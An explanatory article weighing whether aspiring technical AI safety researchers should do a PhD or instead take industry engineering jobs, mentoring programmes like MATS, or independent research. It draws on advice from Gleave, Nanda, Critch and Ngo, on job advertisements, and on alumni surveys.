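# Should aspiring AI safety researchers do a PhD?

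## The routes into AI safety research and what each requires

Technical AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and how to catch and contain those that don't. Most of it is experimental: researchers train models, test for behaviour such as deception, and examine the internal workings of neural networks to find the causes. A smaller theoretical branch uses mathematics and argument to study systems that nobody has built yet. Most of these researchers work in AI companies, universities, nonprofits and a few government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. A doctorate is the normal way into research in most sciences, but it is one of several ways into AI safety, and people in the field have disagreed for years about whether it is worth the time.

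A student who finishes a computer science degree in late 2026 has roughly four options. A PhD that begins in autumn 2027 would end around 2032. A research engineering job at a large AI company pays several hundred thousand dollars a year, but few newcomers get an offer. The student could also join a mentoring programme and work under an experienced researcher for some months, or find a grant and work alone. Many people combine these routes, and the right choice depends a lot on what kind of researcher the student hopes to become.

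### Research leads and research contributors

The usual terms for technical jobs come from Rohin Shah, who now leads the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind. Shah's *FAQ* (2021) divided these jobs into research leads and "research helpers". Charlie Rogers-Smith adapted Shah's list in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) and called the helpers research contributors, which is the more common term today.

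Research leads add value mainly by choosing and directing good projects, while research contributors do so mainly by carrying out, quickly and well, projects that someone else has proposed. Rogers-Smith concedes that the roles overlap, since leads have to be able to run experiments and contributors constantly make small decisions about what to try next. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan (2024) emphasise research agendas, meaning connected programmes of questions with a reason for thinking the answers matter. They describe a lead as someone who can generate ideas for such agendas, filter out the bad ones (an ability known as research taste) and decide how to respond to results.

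Experimental leads and contributors work at the same companies and nonprofits. Leads need strong research taste and moderate programming skill, and contributors need the reverse. Theoretical leads can work almost anywhere, including at home, but they need even better taste because they get so little feedback from reality. Theoretical contributor jobs are rare. In May 2022, Rogers-Smith knew of them only at the Alignment Research Center. *AI safety technical research*, by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, adds a few at Anthropic and Google DeepMind and also counts many PhD students as contributors. Professors are leads who also teach and supervise, and theirs is the only job on the list that requires a PhD.

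Job titles at DeepMind used to reflect this division. Research scientists had to propose and lead projects, while research engineers could do so only after persuading a manager. Titles are a poorer guide now. In a hiring post from the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind's safety team describes a single role, "member of technical staff", with some people leaning towards engineering and others towards science. A graduate comparing offers will therefore learn more by asking who picks the projects than by looking at the title.

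### A PhD

Gleave (2020), in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, wrote that a PhD takes at least three years in the UK and up to six in the United States. He was then a doctoral student at Berkeley and had helped with admissions. He wrote that research experience decides who gets in, that committees judge it by publications and recommendation letters, and that grades only have to be acceptable. A colleague who read 120 applications in one year spent about eight minutes on each.

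Rogers-Smith thought that, very roughly, an applicant needed a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference such as NeurIPS or ICML for a reasonable chance at a top-20 machine learning programme. He acknowledged that managing this before the final year of a degree takes luck, and suggested that those who fall short spend a year or more as a research assistant. Gleave also thought one or two extra years were worthwhile if they led to a place in a top group. With this extra time, the PhD route takes many people six or seven years.

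PhD stipends are low. Gleave and colleagues observe that a stipend feels like getting richer to a new graduate but like a massive pay cut to someone coming from industry. One commenter on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* recalled low pay but excellent job security, and more time to explore one area in depth than they expected to have again.

In exchange, the student gets supervision and freedom, though how much of each depends heavily on the supervisor. The programme guarantees at least some mentoring. With a hands-off supervisor, a student can work on almost any topic, and Gleave and colleagues estimate that the three to five years of funding are enough to try two or more risky research agendas. They advise new students to start on other people's projects, so most of that freedom comes later. The topic may also be unrelated to safety unless the student chose the department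 with safety in mind.

Outside fellowships can ease some of these constraints. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, started an AI Fellowship for PhD students in 2018 with a class of seven. It paid $40,000 a year, plus tuition, fees and $10,000 a year for research costs, for up to five years. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, later set up the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship on similar terms for students whose research bears on existential risk from AI. Both funders have chosen fellows in rounds, so it's worth confirming that one is open before counting on the money for a 2027 start.

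A student who brings their own funding costs a supervisor little, so more supervisors can take them on, and the student doesn't have to work on a topic covered by an existing grant. The fellowship may also pay more than the department would. However, it doesn't guarantee admission or shorten the degree, and it still pays far less than industry. The lowest salary in Google DeepMind's current advertisement for safety engineers is $174,000, so a student on $40,000 would forgo about $670,000 before tax over five years.

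### A research engineering job

A job has no fixed length. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a year or two in one is a good start even for people who plan to do a PhD afterwards, because engineers in companies learn to build and run experiments faster than students do. A manager supervises the work, and colleagues are often excellent. The main drawback is limited freedom, because companies tend to set their research agendas from the top.

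The best-known tests of readiness are a few years old. DeepMind's safety team told aspiring engineers that it would probably interview anyone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. An Anthropic hiring manager wanted to hear from people who could add a complex feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, within a few weeks. AI coding agents have since made both achievements much easier to fake and much less informative. Google DeepMind now allows agents in all its engineering interviews, cares mainly about how productive candidates are with them, and expects most candidates who decline to use them to fail.

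Formal degree requirements have become light, though they vary somewhat between employers. Anthropic sets the same minimum degree requirement for engineers and scientists. It asked for a bachelor's degree or an equivalent mix of education, training and experience in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), posted in June, and set nearly the same minimum in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, posted in March. Its interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, recruits engineers and scientists separately. *Research Engineer, Interpretability* and *Research Scientist, Interpretability* both require a bachelor's degree or equivalent, but the scientist also needs a strong record of research, in any field.

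OpenAI mostly hires engineers and scientists through the same advertisement, with wording that differs by team. For *Researcher, Alignment*, open in November 2026, OpenAI lists "a PhD or equivalent experience in research" among the traits that help a candidate thrive, which is weaker than a requirement. For *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, it calls a PhD or master's "nice to have but not required". It names no degree for *Researcher, Alignment Science* or *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, a job studying whether people can oversee models by reading their written reasoning.

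Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind still sets different degree requirements for engineers and scientists. For *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), it asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience. For scientists working on the safety of its Gemini models, it asks for a PhD "or equivalent practical experience", both in *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* and in the more senior *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026). Rogers-Smith wrote in 2022 that DeepMind explicitly required a PhD of its scientists. By April 2024, the company was accepting equivalent experience in an advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment*, though people discussing the question online that year still believed the outdated requirement applied.

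The UK government's AI Security Institute emphasizes finished work. The essential criteria for its *Research Scientist* role include evidence of research excellence, which can be technical reports as well as peer-reviewed papers. For its *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* role, which is open to junior applicants, the institute asks for at least one substantial completed research project in AI safety, security or alignment.

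| Employer | Job | Degree or research record | Advertised yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Engineer or scientist, alignment | Bachelor's or equivalent | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Anthropic | *Research Engineer, Interpretability* | Bachelor's or equivalent | $315,000–$560,000 |
| Anthropic | Scientist, interpretability | Bachelor's or equivalent, plus research record | $350,000–$850,000 |
| OpenAI | Engineer or scientist, alignment | PhD or equivalent research experience preferred | $295,000–$500,000 |
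| OpenAI | Senior researcher, misalignment | PhD or master's optional | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Engineer or scientist, alignment science | None named | $250,000–$445,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Engineer, AGI safety | Bachelor's or equivalent | $174,000–$253,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Senior staff scientist, Gemini safety | PhD or equivalent, plus a publication | $262,000–$365,000 |
| AI Security Institute | Scientist | Evidence of research excellence | £105,000–£115,000 or £125,000–£135,000, by grade |

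The companies add equity to these figures. The AI Security Institute's totals include a "technical talent allowance", which it tells applicants is a civil service term for ordinary salary.

For a new graduate, experience is the harder obstacle. Google DeepMind wants its safety engineers to have three years of it in software, machine learning engineering or machine learning research. OpenAI wants four or more years in safety or security work for the misalignment job, and for *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* it looks for two years in AI safety and four in research engineering. But for *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*, OpenAI welcomes people with no safety background, though it still wants people who execute well and understand research on the most advanced models. These employers don't insist on a PhD, but students still have to build a record somewhere, and a PhD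 is one place to do it. Only hiring records could show how often a company finds "equivalent experience" in someone without a PhD.

Demand seems to be moving towards engineers. Shah said in an 80,000 Hours interview that fitting safety features into Gemini means working around hundreds of interacting constraints, which raises the need for software engineering relative to machine learning research. He still thought research taste mattered.

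### A mentoring programme

Mentoring programmes developed to help people move from a degree to a first research job. The best known in AI safety is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). Applicants choose particular mentors to apply to, mostly researchers at AI companies, nonprofits and universities, who often set their own selection tasks. Participants do full-time research for ten to twelve weeks, mainly in Berkeley, and receive a stipend, computing resources and regular meetings with their mentor. Some stay for several more months. MATS does not require a PhD, and its participants include current doctoral students, new graduates and working engineers.

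AI companies have built their own versions. Anthropic runs a Fellows Program. Constellation, a Berkeley research centre, handles the applications and provides the workspace. Fellows do not have to meet the company's minimum education requirement for full-time staff.

The main attraction of these programmes is supervision. Gleave and colleagues think most people need at least an hour of a mentor's time every other week to develop judgment about research, and a good programme provides that or more. Topics usually come from the mentor's own agenda, so a scholar has less freedom than a late-stage PhD student, but the commitment is small. In 2020 Gleave told everyone to apply for the residencies AI labs then offered to people without doctorates, because they would learn a lot and could still start a PhD a year later. The same reasoning applies to these programmes, and a paper or a strong letter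 from a mentor also helps with PhD admissions.

### Independent research

Anyone can work as an independent researcher for as long as they have the money. They live on savings or grants, usually for months at a time, without the security of a job or degree programme. Rogers-Smith encouraged newcomers to seek funding even for modest projects such as replicating published papers.

Independent researchers have complete freedom but only the supervision they can arrange for themselves. Gleave and colleagues regard this lack of supervision as the main weakness of the route. Testing an idea can take six months, whereas an experienced mentor can often tell in one conversation that it won't work. They think the loss is modest where experiments give quick answers, as in some interpretability work, and severe where feedback is slow. They suggest that prospective independent researchers ask whether they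 already have most of the skills the project needs, whether they have a track record, and who will give them feedback and how often. Few new graduates have good answers to all of these questions.

Gleave and colleagues advise students to apply for several routes at once and choose after seeing their offers, because the best offer on one route is usually better than the typical offer on another. They favour PhDs for future research leads, but would probably recommend an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit over a low-ranked PhD programme where nobody works on safety.

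## Arguments about where people learn to lead research

Gleave prefers the PhD because he thinks people acquire research taste by bringing many ideas to good researchers and finding out which ones are bad. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the computations inside models, holds much the same view but is far less keen on doctorates, and doesn't have one. The two disagree mainly about where a newcomer is likely to find a good teacher.

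### How people learn research taste

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said research taste includes choosing good projects, judging which direction within a project looks promising, and designing an experiment that is easy to run and still tests the right hypothesis.

Research taste is hard to learn because feedback is slow. A programmer finds out within minutes or hours whether code works. Nanda estimates that someone who designs an experiment learns within days or weeks whether the design was good, and that someone who chooses a project may wait months. He compares developing a researcher's intuitions to training a neural network, which improves with plenty of good data.

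A mentor gives students more data about which research ideas are good than they would get from their own projects alone. If each project takes six months and the student meets the mentor every week, as Gleave and colleagues assume, five years allow about ten finished projects or roughly 250 conversations. The conversations are weaker evidence, because mentors are sometimes wrong and a student who imitates one mentor picks up the mistakes too. Gleave and colleagues therefore advise students to practise predicting the judgment of as many good researchers as they can, including postdocs and senior students, and to expect to disagree with their own supervisor eventually. Nanda suggests an exercise in which the student and mentor each score a list of ideas out of ten, then discuss the ideas on which their scores differ most.

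Both sources say aspiring researchers need more than conversation. Gleave and colleagues warn that people who have ideas but don't test them rarely get far in such a technical field. Nanda tells beginners not to worry about taste at first, but to learn to code and run experiments while relying on a mentor's taste.

The six-month figure dates from 2024. By 2025 Nanda was telling everyone who writes research code to use AI tools to write it. Faster coding lets people test more ideas without help, so the advantage of having a mentor has probably shrunk since Gleave and colleagues wrote, at least for ideas that a quick experiment can settle.

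### The case for a PhD

Gleave and colleagues argue that few people can develop a convincing new research agenda and teach others to do the same, though the field also needs engineers and managers. They estimate that learning to do this takes around five years, and conclude that a future research lead should spend those years wherever they will get the most practice at inventing and judging ideas.

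Advocates of the PhD think a strong programme is usually the place to learn to lead research, because it offers mentors, freedom and several years of funding together. They rate professors in top departments about as highly as senior team leads at the best companies. Professors also have a reason to teach well, because their reputations depend partly on how their students do. The pressure to publish helps too, since it forces students to explain and defend their work to machine learning researchers outside the safety community, whose support AI safety needs.

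Alternatives to a PhD usually offer less freedom, less mentoring, or both. For example, safety nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR often have a fixed research agenda, and many of their staff may be too junior to teach research taste.

The feedback and freedom in this argument can conflict, because a supervisor who lets a student work on anything often isn't around every week. 80,000 Hours warns that a PhD means working alone for long periods with very little supervision, and Nanda also describes academia as high in autonomy and low in support. As a partial solution, Gleave and colleagues advise new students to seek close supervision from whoever has time, which may be a junior professor, a postdoc or an older student, and to switch to their own ideas after a year or two. That plan only works in a department with several people willing to help.

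Gleave and colleagues also limit their claim. They say that most safety roles don't call for a PhD, and that someone who wants to be an excellent research contributor should join a great engineering team. They also accept that if existing approaches to safety are nearly good enough, the most valuable work may be scaling them up, and the field would have less need for new agendas.

Gleave and colleagues concede that a PhD trains people to predict whether a project will work, but does very little to teach them to judge whether the result would matter for safety. A safety research lead needs both skills, so a student in a department where nobody works on safety has to learn the second one elsewhere. They recommend safety workshops and internships, and suggest that students write up their best ideas as one- or two-page proposals. Safety researchers can then comment on whether the idea matters,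 and other AI researchers on whether it is feasible.

One commenter with a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience was more pessimistic, guessing that students usually spend less than 1% of their time learning to develop and evaluate research programmes. This is one person's impression of another field, but it shows why a five-year PhD doesn't necessarily give students that much practice at leading research.

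In *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* (2020), Gleave divided technical work into software engineering, implementing machine learning models, choosing research directions, and theory. He thought good software engineers could usually pick up implementation, but that the last two took a long time to learn and required working beside experienced researchers, in a PhD programme "or an industrial lab". He encouraged most people interested in research to do a PhD, partly because many organisations still insisted on one. By 2024 he had become more doubtful that companies teach people to choose directions, and he barely mentioned the credential. Giving it less weight was sensible, because employers have since relaxed their degree requirements. The case for a PhD now depends much more on what students learn there.

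### The case for finding the best mentor anywhere

Nanda agrees that newcomers need to learn by working with a better researcher. He sees a PhD as one way to do this and a job on a good team as another. In his experience, the person in charge's skill at supervising or managing matters a great deal, and it is different from skill at research. He thinks the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst, because they are too busy. Managers vary just as much. Some give junior staff room to grow as researchers, and others want someone to write code for a fixed agenda. He concludes that differences between individual teams usually matter more than the difference between academia and industry.

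If he is right, general advice about PhDs and industry jobs is of limited use to someone who already has offers. Gleave and colleagues come close to agreeing when they advise students to compare their actual offers. But someone deciding at 20 whether to spend two years building a PhD application has no offers yet, so how PhDs and industry jobs compare on average still matters to them.

Nanda's own mentoring shows how much supervision people can get outside a university. He takes on about eight MATS scholars every six months or so, puts them in pairs, and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. That is three times the minimum that Gleave and colleagues recommend, an hour every other week, though two people share the time. But twelve weeks of these meetings add up to 18 hours, whereas the recommended minimum comes to about 130 hours over a five-year PhD. A commenter on *More people getting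 into AI safety should do a PhD* similarly argued that good taste probably takes years of mentoring. Another replied that many MATS mentors would happily continue after the programme, but had no figures on how often they do.

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a paper is "a portable credential". He said that if the work is good and people have time to notice, they don't care whether the author was at a prestigious university or working alone. The condition about time matters because, as Nanda acknowledges, a PhD from a well-known lab makes people more likely to read the work. He advises people without one to write to researchers at the companies they hope to join, or meet them at conferences.

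Nanda may also be more optimistic because he works in interpretability. People can learn it from free tutorials and run useful experiments on small models with modest computing power, often getting an answer the same day. A student who wants to work on theory, or on experiments that involve training large models, would find his route harder to copy.

Nanda also concedes that the field still needs people who can set new agendas, and that a PhD is often the better place to learn how, because students can work on what they like and nobody can really stop them, while managers in industry are less tolerant. Gleave and colleagues want more people to have this same skill. The two sides are therefore fairly close on how to train agenda-setters, though Nanda puts more weight on what people give up to do a PhD and on how badly it can go.

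Some people think companies train research leads well. In the comments on Gleave's article, one person offered to bet that industry would produce many more alignment researchers than academia, and thought five years as a research engineer taught research skills at least as well as most PhDs. Another, who knew about Google and DeepMind through friends, doubted that the companies' internal incentives suited people learning research from scratch. An OpenAI employee without an undergraduate degree said a manager mentored them directly and they had time to explore their own research directions, but called their case unusual. Management seems to set the research agenda at many companies, but how much freedom a junior researcher has within it depends on the team.

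### What other advisers would say to the same student

A graduate who hopes to lead research might have to choose between a PhD in a top-ten machine learning department, under a respected supervisor who has never worked on safety, and an engineering job on a company's safety team.

80,000 Hours would probably lean towards the PhD. It calls the PhD "practically the default" for future research leads, though it notes that contributors can work their way up and that some industry jobs teach more than a PhD would. It currently tells readers who could get into a top-ten machine learning PhD that this "would put you on track to become a research lead", but advises strong software engineers to apply for contributor jobs right away.

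Shah's advice, as Rogers-Smith adapted it for *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, supports the same conclusion. In this version, Shah argues that most leads have PhDs because the degree teaches research skills that are hard to learn by other routes, and that several people already leading projects without a PhD might plausibly do much better work in five years if they got one. This explanation for why most leads have PhDs is a guess, and there could be other causes.

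Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has worked on AI safety, would tell the graduate to take the PhD. His advice, published in 2018 as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, was to get into a good graduate school and study whatever helps the student personally to understand safety, even if the results are no use to anyone else. The student can contribute to safety later, once they are able to.

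Critch wanted to keep the two stages separate because he feared self-deception. He had met environmentalists who studied the roots of a fairly arbitrary tree and told themselves they were working on climate change. When he asked how the research would help, they could only say that it seemed relevant somehow. He worried that AI companies would fill up with people who cared about safety but did irrelevant work, making everyone feel safer. A student who admits that an early paper is just for practice avoids this self-deception.

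One reader objected that the line between safety and ordinary AI research isn't so clear. For instance, teaching models to learn from fewer examples is a mainstream topic, but it might also help them learn what people value. The objection is fair, though a student can still ask Critch's question about how a particular project would help.

In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Richard Ngo, who was then working on AI governance at OpenAI, wrote that alignment is "mentorship-constrained" and that people with little research experience should look above all for the best possible mentor, for example in a professor's lab or through an internship at an AI company. He was happy for students to look outside the field, because most of the best mentors weren't working on alignment. But PhDs are long, and he thought transformative AI might come soon enough that students should first make sure their supervisor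 would be excited about alignment-relevant work.

Ngo also thought people could begin research before settling any of this, because deep learning is a shallow field compared with physics or mathematics, and first-year undergraduate maths is enough to start experimenting. He suggested working through Nanda's interpretability guide, replicating papers and then trying to improve on their results. In his view, a PhD is therefore one possible source of mentoring, and nobody needs to finish one before doing research.

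Nanda would probably tell the graduate to find out which of the two bosses is the better teacher, and to choose that one.

The sharpest disagreement is over the thesis topic. In 2020 Gleave agreed with Critch that applicants should care more about the quality of the programme than about whether they could work on topics they considered important. He pointed out that students often change topics, that only the top departments cover the whole of AI, and that students learn much from each other. Ngo's condition seems the better guide today, mainly because it is easier to meet than it used to be. In 2020 Gleave could already list good supervisors interested in safety at Berkeley, Stanford and Toronto. However, some academics who would supervise safety research have left for companies, so applicants should check that their intended supervisor is staying.

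The best environment also depends on the research topic. In a 2022 comment on *The role of academia in AI safety*, Steven Byrnes wrote that some projects on his wish list for safety research were clearly well suited to academia and others were a terrible fit.

### Whether academic incentives spoil the training

The harshest comment on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* was that many PhDs teach people to do bad research. According to the commenter, students learn poor methods and a way of writing that sounds clever but hides the meaning. They become possessive about ideas, and some have incentives to commit fraud. The commenter thought almost any other job would prepare someone better for a research career than a PhD under a supervisor who teaches these habits.

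Gleave agreed that such labs exist and that students should never join them, but he disagreed that a PhD without an excellent supervisor is worthless. Even an ordinary programme drills students in basic habits that he often finds missing from safety research by people who have had neither a PhD nor a close mentor. Students learn to compare a new method with a baseline, usually a simpler existing method, to see whether the new one adds anything. They repeat their runs with different random seeds, because a neural network trained twice can give different results by chance. They also report confidence intervals to show how much of a difference might be noise.

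These habits matter, but they don't take five years to learn, and a careful mentor could teach them anywhere. In his other reply, Gleave pointed out that students also learn from classes, labmates, postdocs and peer review, and said that most people he had seen work under a flawed supervisor turned out to be fine researchers. He acknowledged that this might be because PhD programmes admit people who would have done well anyway.

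The need to publish may steer students towards fashionable topics and make them reluctant to admit the weaknesses of their work. Critch, in *Deliberate Grad School* (2015), noted that important and neglected problems may not be trendy enough to get a student a good postdoctoral job. He suggested remembering that nobody has to stay in academia, and thought he might have done more valuable work during his own PhD if he had decided in advance not to take a typical postdoc. Students who hope to work at a company or nonprofit can ignore some of the pressure to publish, but they still need papers that show what they can do.

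More broadly, Critch argued that students have to use a PhD deliberately. He advised choosing a flexible programme in a subject such as mathematics, statistics or theoretical computer science, where less laboratory work leaves time to run seminars, attend talks in other departments and study how productive researchers work. He learned from his own supervisor to pass rough drafts quickly back and forth with a co-author instead of agonising over every revision alone. His advice partly answers the complaint that PhDs waste time, but it suits people who already know what they want. Gleave and colleagues observe that many others waste the freedom on safe, incremental work.

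Companies distort research too. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes policy, communications and legal staff checking papers for anything unflattering, and says the process affects which projects people are willing to take on. This affects Nanda's point about credentials, because a paper can only help someone's career if their employer lets them publish it. A junior researcher who did two years of good internal work but published none of it would be worse placed than a PhD student with two ordinary papers.

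### Questions to ask about a supervisor or manager

All of these advisers would want the graduate to investigate the particular people involved before accepting either offer. Nanda recommends talking to current students or team members in a setting where they can be candid. If someone has a great reputation but their students say bad things, he considers the offer a trap. 80,000 Hours suggests contacting former students as well, who have less to lose by being frank. Between them, the advisers' concerns suggest these questions:

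- **How much time does this person spend with each junior researcher, and what do people learn from it?**
- **Who else would help?** A postdoc or senior colleague with free time can make up for a busy boss.
- **When could a newcomer start testing their own ideas, and who could say no?** This matters most to future research leads, and at a company the answer may be "never".
- **Would this person be excited about safety research?** A supervisor who merely tolerates the topic will have less to teach about which results matter.
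- **What happens when a result doesn't replicate?** Gleave warns of labs that quietly ignore such failures.
- **Can junior people publish, and would this person write them a strong reference?** Engineers who may apply for a PhD later need both.
- **What would current students or staff change about working here?** Nanda has heard of PhD supervisors who delay their students' graduation to get more work out of them, which an applicant is unlikely to learn from the supervisor.

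## What researchers' careers and surveys show

Alex Turner started a PhD in Oregon in 2016 and at first worked on computational chemistry. A year later he read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the risks from AI that is smarter than people, and it convinced him that safety was a serious problem. He taught himself a lot of mathematics, got a 2018 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and found a new supervisor who would let him work on safety. He remembers thinking that he would rather be expelled than miss the internship.

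Turner (2022) reviewed the four years of his PhD in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*. He wrote a dissertation and a series of essays about what it means for an AI to have an impact on the world. He also found a mathematical explanation of why agents with very different goals would tend to seek power, which was still a mystery to him in 2019. He used to be bad at writing academic papers, but by the end NeurIPS had selected two of his as spotlights, a distinction it gives to some accepted papers. He was about to start a postdoc at CHAI.

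Much of Turner's essay is about his mistakes. He studied subjects such as topology partly because he felt obliged to know as much as the thinkers he admired. He worried about upvotes, and about someone tearing his posts apart on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish. When a high-status person wrote something confusing, he assumed he had misread it. In 2019 another researcher, Daniel Filan, suggested that he sketch the alignment problem from end to end. Turner didn't feel ready, and proving new theorems felt good, so he kept doing that. He thinks he should have moved on much earlier from his work on power-seeking and on limiting an AI's side effects. He noticed most of these mistakes only in his last spring as a student.

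Several of these mistakes could have happened outside a PhD. An engineer who reads LessWrong can worry about upvotes too. The PhD probably contributed more to the years spent on comfortable problems, because a student who is free to choose what to work on can go a long time without anyone asking whether the theorems are helping. But the same freedom let Turner abandon computational chemistry, and few employers would let a junior employee change fields like that.

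Turner may also be too hard on his results. One commenter, who had also given up on side-effect research, thought the power-seeking work was useful and had often sent the paper to researchers at DeepMind, for whom a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference than older writing on the subject. Turner doubted that anyone would ever say the alignment problem had been solved thanks to this work, while the commenter found it plausible that someone would. Two well-informed people disagreed this much about one PhD, so counting papers won't settle which route produces the best research.

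### People who left a PhD or never started one

*PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, tells the stories of two people who had left PhDs for engineering jobs. Stanford admitted one of them, Daniel Ziegler, to a machine learning PhD although he had almost no experience in the field. His undergraduate research had been on proving that a file system would never lose data. He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do and no research plan he believed in, and a genetic test had just given him a false alarm about a rare heart condition.

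After a couple of months off, Ziegler spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI. He and a housemate went through a list of about 50 papers on deep reinforcement learning, reading one or two a day, and picked a handful to reproduce. He sometimes coded for 12 hours a day. OpenAI hired him, and he also had an offer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older safety nonprofit.

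Catherine Olsson left a computational neuroscience PhD at New York University with a master's degree after three years. She found the work solitary and slow, and she had started without a particular question to answer. She would have left after two years, but NYU was less flexible about leave than Stanford, so she spent another year trying to make it work. In 2016 she wrote to Greg Brockman at OpenAI, whom she knew slightly from MIT, did a trial project in her spare time and got a job as a software engineer. She later moved to Google Brain and then, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety researcher career review*, to Anthropic.

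The episode's introduction compares Ziegler's six weeks with the six years his PhD might have taken. This exaggerates the time he saved, because he said he would have hoped to do useful safety research during the PhD, and because the six weeks came on top of a computer science degree from MIT. His job also differed from the one a PhD usually leads to. In 2018 he was mostly implementing ideas from OpenAI's research scientists, though he made many of the smaller decisions himself. Olsson said that choosing a research direction and leading it alone was not yet one of her strengths.

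Both had become research contributors, and their careers are good evidence that a strong programmer could become one quickly at the time. OpenAI's six-person safety team had just advertised for a software engineer who didn't need to know any machine learning. Olsson said the path was short "at least right now, in 2018", and the experience employers now ask for suggests it has become longer.

Nanda's career is better evidence that people can become research leads without a PhD. After his undergraduate degree, he spent a year on internships at three safety labs. Chris Olah, who has no undergraduate degree himself, then hired him at Anthropic as roughly the fourth member of its interpretability team. Nanda later joined Google DeepMind expecting to do his own research, and took over the team when its lead stepped down a few months later.

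Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his success was mostly luck. He said people in a tiny, fast-growing field can quickly become some of its most experienced researchers, whether or not they are especially good. Interpretability now has hundreds of researchers, so a graduate starting in 2027 can't repeat his early start there, though they might find another small field that is about to grow.

Josh Engels was doing a PhD in interpretability when Nanda, impressed by his research, persuaded him to leave a few years early and join the DeepMind team. Nanda thinks this was the right decision, though he admits he is biased. Engels doesn't have a doctorate, but he was a PhD student when he did the research that got him the job, so his case doesn't show that people can succeed without starting a PhD.

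*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who quit a German PhD in technical AI safety and is pleased with how it turned out. Before starting, the writer planned to review the decision later and leave if necessary. When the time came, they were unhappy and unproductive, and no longer believed their work would matter. They argue that most academic papers have no effect on the world, partly because academics are too far from AI companies to know which problems are urgent. They also lacked the computing power to try some of their ideas, which they called a "medium-sized deal" when a reader asked how serious it was. Academics can often show that an idea works on a small model, but someone with a bigger budget then has to like it enough to test it at scale.

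The writer calls these "somewhat hot takes" and says that some are second-hand and that they may not apply outside Germany. The writer still thinks a PhD can be the best choice for someone who has tried and failed to get a safety job, needs a visa or wants to be a professor. A commenter replied that anyone who wants to do research should do a PhD if they can get one, because it is the easiest source of research funding for people without a doctorate. The commenter was also advertising a doctoral programme at Lancaster University, but the point is reasonable for people who would otherwise live from grant to grant.

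### Unhappiness and dropping out

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* also warns that PhDs harm students' mental health on average. This is based on the writer's own experience, the people around them and studies, but no figures are given. The writer blames working alone on hard problems with little help, going months without encouragement, and the randomness of peer review. Olsson was unhappy for a long time without knowing why, since her lab and project seemed good. Nanda knows many people who were miserable during PhDs and others who loved them.

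An applicant can't use these stories to estimate how likely they are to be unhappy. A high rate of depression among PhD students would also be hard to interpret, because the cause might be the PhD, the kind of people who start one, or having little money in one's twenties. The most useful studies would follow people from before they enrolled and compare them with similar graduates who took jobs. Results on computer science students, who can usually find a well-paid job if they want to leave, would also be useful to someone considering a PhD in AI safety.

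Completion rates are also hard to interpret, because Ziegler, Olsson and Engels would all count as dropouts. Olsson left after three unhappy years, but Engels left for the kind of job that many people do a PhD to get. A department that lost many students to such jobs would have a low completion rate but might still be an excellent place to start a PhD.

### Interviews with researchers and surveys of MATS alumni

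*How to become an AI safety researcher* describes interviews with eleven people, including Turner, who was still finishing his PhD. Three of the eleven had dropped out of a PhD, and almost all the others were doing one or had finished. William Saunders, for example, worked at Google for a year and a half, started a machine learning PhD, left before writing a thesis and later joined OpenAI's alignment team. Ondrej Bajgar moved from a job at IBM to a research programme and then to a PhD at Oxford. John Wentworth worked as a data scientist for five years and then got a grant to do theoretical research on his own.

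At least six of the eleven interviewees were still PhD students, so the interviews provide little evidence about where a PhD leads. The interviewer acknowledges that the sample wasn't random and that survivorship bias is a problem. People who tried the same routes and gave up were not interviewed.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing independent alignment research, for a total of 78%. The share among all those surveyed would be about 36% if none of the people who didn't reply did such work, and about 90% if they all did. In an advertisement for its summer 2026 programme, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security.

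A fifth of the people who answered the 2024 survey had a PhD, but MATS didn't report their outcomes separately. Even a large difference between respondents with and without PhDs could have been due to chance, because only about 14 had one, and a single person changing jobs would have moved that group's result by seven percentage points.

Many people do the MATS mentoring programme before or during a PhD, not as a replacement for one. In the winter of 2023–24, 48% of MATS scholars were studying for a bachelor's degree, master's degree or PhD. Of the 36 scholars who stayed on for an extension in 2024, MATS found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. By that December, 22% of the 36 were pursuing a PhD and 17% had not found a job.

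*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (MATS, 2026) analyzes three cohorts of 55 to 67 scholars each. Information from the application forms, including level of education, accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of the scholars. Nothing on the forms strongly predicted ratings in all three cohorts, so mentors did not consistently give much higher ratings to people with more advanced degrees.

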